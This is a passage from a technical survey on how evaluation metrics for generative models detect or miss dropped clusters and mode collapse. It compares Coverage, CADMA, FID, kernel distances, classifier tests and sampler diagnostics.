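The same people designed the metric and chose the tests, and the "correct" answer assumes their definition of coverage. The generator still reaches all seven clusters until the last step, so coverage would be 1 until then under a definition that only requires each cluster to be reachable. The large errors for Recall and Coverage partly reflect this difference in definition. The gap between Clipped Coverage and CADMA is small, and Clipped Coverage does slightly better in one of the four tests.

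The new scores are more useful for comparing real generators. On ImageNet, *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) reports a Recall of 0.76 for both a latent diffusion model and RQ-Transformer, which generates images as sequences of tokens. Coverage was 0.93 for the diffusion model and 0.59 for RQ-Transformer, and *CADMA* gives them capacity-aware scores of 0.757 and 0.410, respectively.

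*CADMA* also shows why $C$ isn't a pure measure of variety. Raising the guidance scale of the diffusion model DiT from 1.5 to 4 increased $C$ from 0.786 to 0.826, even though strong guidance normally reduces variety. The collapse score rose from 0.042 to 0.145, but the share of samples outside every ball fell from about 17% to 3%. $C$ increased because many more samples were realistic enough to be matched, which outweighed the crowding.

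### A benchmark of simple checks

In *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of metrics on artificial data. Each pair has a fidelity metric, which measures how realistic the samples are, and a diversity metric, such as Recall or Coverage. They collected failures reported in earlier papers, added new ones, and turned them into checks with exact criteria that a program could apply.

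Most checks have two main criteria. The purpose criterion requires the metric to move in the right direction as the generator gets better or worse. The bounds criterion is stricter and requires values within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in extreme cases. When a check uses several dimensions, usually 1, 8 and 64, a metric must pass in all of them.

Three of the checks involve dropped clusters. In two of them, the real data have ten clusters, and the generator loses nine of them either one at a time or all together. In the third, the real data have five clusters. The generator starts with one of them, adds the other four, and then adds five that don't exist in the data. A diversity metric should rise at first and then stay high. The results for the purpose criterion were:

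| | Lost one at a time | Lost together | Real clusters added, then false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Coverage | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| β-Recall | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Recall Cover | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Symmetric Recall | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Probabilistic Recall | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Probabilistic Recall, which replaces the yes-or-no test for each ball with a probability that falls with distance, was the only metric to pass all three. But it failed the bounds criterion in each, so its value doesn't show how good a generator is in absolute terms. Coverage passed the bounds criterion in the first two.

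Coverage narrowly fails the third check. When the generator has ten clusters, each real cluster gets half the samples it should. By the formula above, Coverage would fall from 0.97 to 0.87, a drop slightly larger than the 0.1 the check allows. This is a fault only if a diversity metric should ignore how many samples each cluster receives.

### One wide component over two clusters

The most relevant check for unimodal coverage compares two real clusters with a single wide generated one. The real data are an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at $-\mu/2$ and $\mu/2$ in every coordinate. The generated data are one Gaussian centred at zero with variance $1 + \mu^2$. The two distributions are identical at $\mu = 0$. As $\mu$ rises to 5, the real clusters separate and the generated Gaussian spreads over both clusters and the gap between them.

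Räisä and colleagues decided that a diversity metric met their purpose criterion if it stayed level to within 0.05 or fell by at least 0.2. They accepted a level value because the wide cloud still reaches both clusters, and a fall because few generated samples land where the real data are dense. All six diversity metrics failed this criterion. Coverage and Recall Cover passed the bounds criterion, which only requires a value near 1 when the distributions are identical.

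The formula for Coverage helps explain why it fails. In one dimension with $\mu = 5$, averaging the formula over the real data gives a Coverage of about 0.86, compared with 0.97 for a perfect generator. That drop is too large to treat Coverage as unchanged, but it isn't a clear fall either. In 64 dimensions, generated samples are typically about 45 units from each centre, while real samples are about 8 from their own, so Coverage should be close to zero. Coverage therefore also behaves inconsistently across dimensions.

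The generated cloud in this check is wider than a well-fitted single Gaussian would be. At $\mu = 5$ its variance is 26, compared with 7.25 in each coordinate for the real data. In one dimension, about a third of the generated samples land more than 5 units from the midpoint, compared with 0.6% of the real data, so the check doesn't isolate the effect of bridging. But a closer fit gives a similar result. In the earlier example of a single Gaussian fitted to two clusters by forward KL, 36% of the samples fell in the middle of the gap, and coverage would be about 0.88.

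All six fidelity metrics passed the purpose criterion on this check. One of them, Precision, is the share of generated samples that fall inside a ball around some real sample, so it drops when samples land in the gap. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same point about pairing the two kinds of metric, noting that diffuse, poor samples can have high recall and low precision. So a high Recall or Coverage alone can't rule out unimodal coverage.

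Clipped Coverage should do better because it counts how many samples reach each ball. By a similar calculation, it would fall to about 0.54 in one dimension at $\mu = 5$. *CADMA*'s capacity-aware score should fall to about the same value if the balls are small, because the two distributions overlap by that amount. Neither score alone would show whether the generator had bridged the clusters or dropped one, but *CADMA*'s share of samples outside every ball could help distinguish the two cases.

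#### How strong is the criticism?

Räisä and colleagues answer three objections to their position. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic. They reply that simple data let them isolate one problem at a time, and that a metric that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complex data. The second is that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed. They accept this, but argue that every metric fails so many checks that removing a few wouldn't change the conclusion. The third is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. They agree, as long as users know which failures matter in their case.

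The second reply is weaker when applied to a particular metric than to the overall conclusion. A pass or fail doesn't show the size of an error, and Coverage would narrowly fail the third dropping check because of where the limit was set. The wide-component result is more serious, because a metric that drops only from 0.97 to 0.86 gives little warning of a major failure.

Later work answers some of the criticism. Salvy and colleagues report that their metrics also perform well on this benchmark, though they call some of its criteria harsh and one incorrect. Their calibration addresses the complaint that no metric's value has a clear absolute meaning. *CADMA* cites the benchmark as motivation but uses other tests, so its result on the wide-component check is still only predicted.

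### Choosing the number of neighbours

A larger $k$ makes every ball larger, which raises both Recall and Coverage. Vashist and colleagues compared 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 10,000 samples from iMF-XL/2, a one-step image generator, using features from the Inception image classifier. The last column gives the expected Coverage of a perfect generator, $1 - 2^{-k}$.

| $k$ | Recall | Coverage | Coverage of a perfect generator |
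|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this test, Coverage couldn't distinguish the model from a perfect generator at any of these settings. But the model wasn't perfect, because Vashist and colleagues used a different feature network and found several other models whose samples were closer to the real images.

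They suggest replacing the balls with the average distance from each real sample to its nearest generated one, which they call Chamfer-Coverage. This score worsened when they concentrated the ImageNet photographs in 100 classes, while Recall improved. But the distance has no fixed scale and falls as the number of generated samples grows, so it must be compared with the distance for an equally large set of real samples.

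CADMA needs larger balls than Coverage does. With a small $k$, few samples can be paired, so even matched sets of real images score well below 1. In the team's tests on CIFAR-10, the score was stable for $k$ between 40 and 80. They normally used 70, but used 20 to compare large image generators, so the scores from those comparisons are safer for ranking models than for judging how much of the data each one covers.

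### Choosing the feature space

Naeem and colleagues showed how much the feature network affects Recall and Coverage by testing a GAN that generates spoken digits as spectrograms. With features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, Recall was 0.029 and Coverage was 0.020, although the samples included many different digits. With a randomly initialised network with 64 output features, the scores were 0.572 and 0.653. The researchers recommend random features for data that look very different from photographs.

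For ordinary images, Salvy and colleagues used DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, as did *CADMA*. Other recent work still uses Inception, including *ROMS-IMLE* (2026), which reports Recall with $k = 3$. Salvy and colleagues say the best choice of features remains an open question. The best choice may also depend on what the metric is for. *M3-Score*, for example, uses features from one layer of its network to measure coverage and from another to detect memorised images.

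A feature space can also hide a missing cluster. If the features don't distinguish sevens with a crossbar from sevens without one, the two kinds will lie close together, and samples of one will cover the other. Random features can have this problem too. Before using a metric, one can remove a known cluster from a set of real samples and check that the score falls.

### What changes in high dimensions

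Coverage can be close to 1 even if the generator produces almost no variety within a cluster. The centre of a high-dimensional cluster is closer to most samples than they are to each other, so one generated sample there lies inside most of the real samples' balls, unless the dataset is large enough for samples to have much closer neighbours. This is the same effect by which one added point hid two clusters on a t-SNE map.

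VAEs may be prone to this because they tend to produce averages. In *CADMA*'s comparison of nine face generators, a VAE had the highest Precision, 0.448, but also the highest collapse score, 0.223. A latent diffusion model had nearly the same Precision, 0.430, but a collapse score of 0.067.

Recall can stay high when the generated samples are too spread out, whereas Coverage can stay high when they are too concentrated. One of Räisä and colleagues' checks places real and generated samples on the surfaces of two concentric spheres, the real one with radius 1 and the generated one with radius $R$. In high dimensions, a real and a generated sample are typically $\sqrt{1 + R^2}$ apart, and two generated samples are about $R\sqrt{2}$ apart. The second distance is larger whenever $R$ is above 1, so Recall can stay high even though the spheres differ. Symmetric Recall, which takes the lower of Recall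 and Coverage, was the only diversity metric to pass this check.

Extra dimensions can also hide a real difference. In another check, two Gaussians were almost completely separate in one dimension and identical in up to 1,000 others, and all the metrics failed. The same could happen if two clusters differ in only a few of a network's features.

### Looking at the uncovered samples

All these scores are averages over the real data, so losing a cluster with 1% of the data lowers Coverage by only about 0.01. The loss is easier to see in the list of uncovered real samples. With $k = 5$, even a perfect generator would leave about 3% of the real samples uncovered, but they would be scattered across the data. A group of similar uncovered samples is a much stronger sign of a lost cluster.

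*CADMA* did this with 25,000 CIFAR-10 images generated by StyleGAN-XL. The uncovered real images included roosters and old-style aircraft. Ostrich-like birds had some generated images nearby, but too few. The generator also produced too many red cars.

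## What losses, likelihoods and distance scores overlook

A list of the real samples that a generator fails to cover shows which part of the data it has missed. Researchers more often report a single number, such as a training loss, a likelihood or a distance between real and generated samples. Each of these can look good when clusters are missing, for different reasons.

### GAN losses

A GAN's loss measures how well one network performs against the other, so it has no fixed relation to how well the samples match the data. If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs one half for every sample, the objective is −1.39 whatever the generator produces, the same value as at the ideal equilibrium.

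In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) trained a GAN on a ring of two-dimensional Gaussians, with settings chosen to make it converge, collapse or diverge. When it converged, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's loss rose before both levelled off. The curves behaved similarly when the GAN settled into mode collapse. When it diverged, the average losses were much lower than when it converged.

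*A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (2018) proposes tracking the duality gap instead. This is the most that the two networks could gain if each in turn improved while the other stayed fixed:

$$\max_{D'} V(D', G) - \min_{G'} V(D, G').$$

The gap is zero at the equilibrium and is never smaller than the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and the samples. For example, suppose a generator covers only one of two equal clusters and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The first term is −0.955 and the second is −1.386, so the gap is 0.43, even though the objective equals its equilibrium value.

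Finding the exact gap is infeasible, so the method estimates it by training copies of the two networks for a limited number of steps. On toy data, this was enough to detect generators that kept switching between clusters. Sidheekh and colleagues found that the method often fails when a GAN has settled into collapse. The gradients are then close to zero, so training barely changes the copies and the estimated gap is also close to zero. Slightly changing the copies' weights at random before training them usually solves this problem. A clearly positive gap then shows that the GAN hasn't reached a proper equilibrium, but not whether it has dropped a cluster or failed in some other way.

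### Likelihood

Likelihood should be better evidence, since it directly measures fit to real examples. It heavily penalizes a model that gives a cluster almost no probability, as the comparison of forward and reverse KL showed. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the model underweights the cluster, so a model can make a cluster very rare with only a small drop in log-likelihood.

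Theis and colleagues made this point with a mixture of two models. Let $p$ be an excellent model and $q$ a bad one, and draw from $p$ only 1% of the time. For any example $x$,

$$\log[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \ge \log p(x) - \log 100.$$

The mixture therefore loses at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats (units of natural logarithm), compared with the excellent model. Models of CIFAR-10 images can differ by thousands of nats. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so 4.61 nats is only 0.0015 nats per number.

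The bad model $q$ could produce flawless samples from a single cluster instead of random noise. If that cluster holds 10% of the data, every other cluster gets a hundredth of its proper share and the missing mass is 0.89, but the likelihood would hardly change.

A shortage in one rare cluster has an even smaller effect. If a model gives a 1% cluster only 0.01% of its samples and is otherwise accurate, the average log-likelihood falls by 0.04 nats per example. So a good likelihood on held-out data is evidence that the model gives some probability to every sizeable cluster, but not that it generates them in roughly the right proportions.

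GANs don't provide a likelihood, so researchers used to estimate one from samples. The usual method, a Parzen window estimate, places a small Gaussian around each generated sample and calculates how much probability the mixture gives to real test examples. Theis and colleagues compared such estimates on MNIST. A GAN scored 225 nats, samples from the true distribution scored 243, and a simple model built with k-means scored 313. Because these estimates can rank a crude model above real data, they are poor evidence of coverage.

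### The Fréchet distance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID, which earlier sections used to compare models. FID fits one Gaussian to the features of the real images and another to the features of the generated ones. If their means are $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and their covariance matrices are $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$, the Fréchet distance is

$$\|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right).$$

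In one dimension, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lee and Kim (2026) note in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* that researchers also apply the formula to videos and protein structures, using features from other networks.

The formula depends only on means and covariances. In the example from the section on VAEs, the single Gaussian $N(0, 10)$ has the same mean and variance as the equal mixture of $N(-3, 1)$ and $N(3, 1)$. The Fréchet distance between them is therefore zero, even though the single Gaussian fills the gap between the clusters.

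*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that every distribution with some spread has a different distribution at distance zero from it. One example is the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance or, if the original is already Gaussian, a distribution over separate points with that mean and covariance.

Chen also tried this on image features. A random draw from a Gaussian fitted to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images had a Fréchet distance of 1.16 from those images, while a fresh set of real images scored 2.52. The Gaussian probably did better because it was fitted to the reference images themselves, while the fresh images differed from them by chance.

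In a more extreme test, Chen started with 512 images of noise and adjusted their pixels until their features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for held-out photographs. Ordinary generators don't optimise their images against FID in this way, so the test shows that FID can fail like this, but not how often it does.

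More samples don't solve the problem. Chen built a set of features with two artificial clusters and the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features. With 2,000 samples, its FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 for another set of real features. With 25,000 samples, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. Because FID changes this much with sample size, scores are comparable only when they come from equal numbers of samples.

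FID can still detect dropped clusters well, because losing a whole class usually moves the mean. Chen tested this with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times and checks whether the original score is unusually large. The "generated" samples were real photographs with some classes removed. With 200 images in each set, FID detected the loss of two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in 93% of trials, Coverage in 86% and Recall in 10%. When half of the 200 Tiny-ImageNet classes were missing, FID detected the loss in 94% of trials, Coverage in 33% and Recall in 28%.

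Within-cluster collapse may be harder to detect, since FID did poorly when Chen shrank all the features towards their overall mean. In comparisons between mild and severe shrinkage, FID was worse for the severe version only 27% of the time, which is below chance. With 2,500 images, features shrunk by 10% even scored slightly better than unchanged real ones (19.43 against 19.50, where lower is better).

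A high FID is also hard to interpret. Lee and Kim split the distance into contributions from different directions in feature space, which sum to the total. When they increased the number of sampling steps in Stable Diffusion, its images scored better on a model of human preferences, but their FID against a set of everyday photographs got worse. Two thirds of the increase came from one direction, which roughly separated cluttered scenes from simple ones with one subject. The breakdown helps explain a high score, but it can't recover information that the means and covariances leave out, because when the FID is zero, every contribution is zero too.

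### Kernel distances

Kernel distances can compare more than means and covariances. A kernel $k(x, y)$ is a measure of similarity between two samples. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = K_{rr} + K_{gg} - 2K_{rg}.$$

Here $K_{rr}$ is the average of $k$ over pairs of real samples, $K_{gg}$ over pairs of generated samples, and $K_{rg}$ over pairs with one of each. A common choice of $k$ is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, whose width $\sigma$ sets how close two samples must be to count as similar. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) explains that the exact MMD with this kernel is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

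The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses a different kernel, $(1 + x^\top y/d)^3$, where $d$ is the number of features. This kernel compares only averages of products of up to three features. The mixture and the single Gaussian agree on all of these because both are symmetric about zero, so their distance under this kernel is also zero.

The table compares three imperfect generators for the two-cluster data. One is the single Gaussian, one produces both clusters perfectly but in shares of 60% and 40%, and one drops a cluster.

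| Generator | Fréchet distance | MMD², KID's kernel | MMD², Gaussian kernel, width 1 | MMD², Gaussian kernel, width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cloud, $N(0, 10)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |
| Both clusters, 60% and 40% | 0.36 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.0032 |
| One cluster only | 13.7 | 1,323 | 0.29 | 0.080 |

The missing cluster gets the worst value on all four scores, but only the narrow Gaussian kernel gives the single cloud a worse score than slightly wrong proportions. The wide kernel's score for the cloud is nonzero but so small that sampling error would hide it in practice, because a very wide kernel mostly compares the means, which are equal here.

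#### A cluster loss that barely moves the mean

In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) tested kernel distances in five feature spaces, one for written music, two for audio and two for images. They took two random sets of 780 real samples, altered one set, and ran a permutation test with a 5% false-alarm rate. They tried KID's kernel, a Gaussian kernel as wide as the median distance between samples, a much narrower Gaussian kernel, and a test that combines many kernels.

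To simulate a partly missing cluster, the researchers divided the data into ten groups with k-means and deleted half of one group. Deleting half of the largest group shifted the mean, and the two standard kernels, KID's and the median-width kernel, detected the loss through that shift. After the researchers subtracted the shift, these kernels detected the remaining difference in at most 8% of runs in the music and audio spaces.

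They then chose the group whose loss would move the mean least. No kernel test detected this loss in more than 7 of 50 runs in any space, hardly above the false alarm rate on unaltered data. The Fréchet distance detected it in 1 to 4 of 20 runs, and a test based on Precision, Recall, Coverage and a related fidelity metric detected it in 0 to 2 of 20.

This was a small loss, and larger samples might have revealed it, but counting samples would have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. If the ten groups were equal in size, the affected one would fall from about 78 samples to 41. The between-bin test from the section on counting gives a $z$ of 3.5, above the limit of 2.8 for ten bins. The comparison favours counting because the bins match the missing group exactly, and a smaller group would be harder to detect.

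The researchers also simulated within-cluster collapse by moving every sample towards the centre of its group. The median-width kernel detected this in at least 19 of 20 runs in every space. KID's kernel detected a mild version in at most 2 of 20 runs, so an unchanged KID is weak evidence that a model has kept its variety.

### Training a classifier to find the difference

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) recommends evaluating generative models with a classifier two-sample test. The test trains a classifier to tell real samples from generated ones, then measures its accuracy on new samples, half of them real. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no difference.

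Suppose a generator drops a cluster with a share $w$ of the data and reproduces the rest in the right proportions. The best classifier would label every sample in the missing cluster as real. Everywhere else, generated samples are slightly more common than real ones, so it would label the rest as generated. It would be right about all the generated samples and a share $w$ of the real ones, which gives an accuracy of

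$$\frac{1 + w}{2} = 50\% + \frac{w}{2}.$$

If a model drops a cluster with 10% of the data but otherwise matches the data, a classifier can distinguish real samples from generated ones with at most 55% accuracy. For a cluster with 1% of the data, the limit is 50.5%. Even with a perfect classifier, the test would require about 27,000 samples for an even chance of distinguishing 50.5% from guessing at the 5% level. If we already know what the 1% cluster looks like, its absence from 299 generated samples is significant at the same level.

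Real classifiers can also fall short of the best possible accuracy. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data from several clusters, where the best possible accuracy was 65%. Their classifier scored about 50% when it had too few training samples or too few hidden units. In Chen's trials with 200 images in each set, a classifier test detected the two missing CIFAR-10 classes only 15% of the time, although the best possible accuracy under the formula was 60%. An accuracy close to 50% is reassuring only if the same classifier can detect a cluster deliberately removed from real data.

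High classifier accuracy doesn't show that clusters are missing either. If a generator shifts every coordinate of Gaussian data by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best possible classifier is 55% accurate in one dimension but 89% accurate in 100, because the small differences add up. When Bischoff and colleagues modelled handwritten 1s with a single Gaussian and with a mixture of 20, the classifier was 100% accurate for both, although the mixture's samples looked better.

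*An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) uses a simpler classifier that gives each sample the label of its nearest neighbour, and reports its accuracy separately for real and generated samples. If the generated samples concentrate near the cluster centres, most of their nearest neighbours are also generated, so accuracy on them is high. Many real samples also have generated nearest neighbours, so accuracy on the real ones is low. Accuracies of 90% and 10%, for example, would average to 50%, the same score as when the classifier can't distinguish real samples from generated ones.

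### Judging a model by its own samples

The two-sample scores all need real data for comparison. Some generators, called neural samplers, learn without any. They learn from an energy function $E(x)$, a formula that gives the density of the target distribution up to a constant:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}.$$

For example, the energy might describe how unfavourable an arrangement of atoms is. The normalising constant $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is usually unknown. The flows that Xu trained with reverse KL, from the section on diffusion models, are samplers of this kind.

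With no real samples to use, people usually check a sampler with its own. If $q(x)$ is the sampler's density, each draw $x_i$ has a weight $w_i = e^{-E(x_i)}/q(x_i)$, which is large where the sampler produces too little. The effective sample size, as a share of the $n$ draws, is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 if all the weights are the same, and it falls as they become more uneven.

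Xu constructed a sampler that reproduced one of eight Gaussian clusters exactly and ignored the others. That cluster had 12.9% of the target's probability, so the sampler missed 87%, but its effective sample size was about 0.99. Inside the cluster, the sampler's density was too high by the same factor everywhere, so every draw had nearly the same weight. The weights would have been enormous in the other seven clusters, but the sampler never produced a draw there. Flows trained in the ordinary way also had high effective sample sizes, from 0.91 to 0.97, when they covered only two of the eight clusters.

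#### Comparing normalising constants

Another check uses the average weight, which estimates $Z$. If the sampler misses some clusters, the average comes only from the part of the target that it covers, so the expected value is

$$Z\,(1 - \text{lost support}),$$

where lost support is the total share of the clusters that receive no samples. Comparing this with a separate estimate of $Z$ reveals the lost support. But if the sampler reaches every cluster, the expected average is exactly $Z$, however wrong the proportions are. Where the sampler produces too many draws, their weights are too small by the same factor, and the errors cancel.

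This example uses the target from the first section, with cluster shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and samplers that match the target's distribution exactly within each cluster they reach.

| Sampler's shares | Lost support | Misallocated weight | Effective sample size | Average weight divided by $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 1 |

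The effective sample size is perfect for the first sampler even though it has lost half the target, and the average weight is perfect for the third, which has the wrong proportions. Using both checks would catch all three, but checking the average weight requires a good independent estimate of $Z$, which can take more compute than training the sampler.

Xu confirmed the second weakness with samplers built to reach every cluster but in the wrong proportions. They misallocated up to 64% of the probability, but comparing normalising constants gave a missing mass of zero every time. Both failures also occurred in trained samplers. Two runs with the same design and the same 32-cluster target had nearly equal missing mass, 0.57 and 0.56, but the first reached only one cluster and the second reached all 32. These samplers produced draws without a density $q(x)$, so neither check was possible.

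#### Searching for missed clusters

Xu proposed searching the energy function for clusters instead of relying on the sampler to find them:

1. Start from many random points and move each one uphill in density until it reaches a peak. Use the curvature of the density in the last steps to settle on true peaks, then merge duplicates.
2. Estimate each cluster's probability from the height and curvature of its peak, treating the cluster as a Gaussian. Divide by the total to get the shares $\hat p_j$.
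3. Draw samples from the sampler and assign each one to the nearest peak, adjusting distances for the shape of the cluster. This gives the shares $\hat q_j$.
4. Add up the shortfalls to get the missing mass.

The search needs to find only one point in each missed cluster, so it takes much less compute than retraining the sampler. On two targets with 32 clusters, the estimated missing mass was off by about 0.001, using 2.7% of the compute needed for training. On the eight-Gaussian target, the error was 0.018 with the same share of compute and 0.0001 with 10.4%. These clusters were well separated and had only 16 dimensions. Xu expects the search to take as much compute as training at around 700 dimensions.

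To judge whether the search has found enough peaks, Xu compares those found from all the starting points with those found from a quarter of them. If the larger search finds many more peaks or much more probability, it is probably incomplete. Sixteen of the 60 searches passed both this check and a limit on how much probability lies in peaks found only once, and 15 of those 16 had errors below 0.01.

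#### Why no search can prove that nothing is missing

However many points a search examines, there could be another cluster far from all of them. Xu proved this by taking any target and adding a narrow Gaussian peak far from every examined point. The peak's density falls so quickly with distance that it changes the energy function, its slope and its curvature at those points by less than the computer's rounding error. The search therefore follows the same steps and gives the same answer with or without the peak. Yet the peak can hold almost all of the probability, so a sampler that covers the original target perfectly may miss nearly all of the new one.

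Starting a search from more points makes it less likely to miss a cluster, but can't rule that out. If only one starting point in 1,000 leads to a cluster, a search from 1,024 points has a 36% chance of missing it. Comparing the full search with one that uses a quarter of the same points doesn't reveal the problem, because any cluster the full search misses, the smaller one misses too. In one of Xu's tests on the eight-Gaussian target, for example, both searches found the same four clusters, and the estimated missing mass was wrong by 0.29.

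A cluster can also hold a lot of probability and still be hard to find. Xu tried the search on a group of 13 atoms with about 1,500 stable arrangements. Five searches from 6,000 starting points each found the arrangement with the lowest energy, but only 413 to 446 arrangements per search. At low temperatures, almost all the probability is in that lowest-energy arrangement, so there are no other sizeable clusters to miss. At higher temperatures, the probability is spread over several arrangements, and searches from 500 points found arrangements with only 3% to 4% as much probability in total as those found by the larger searches.
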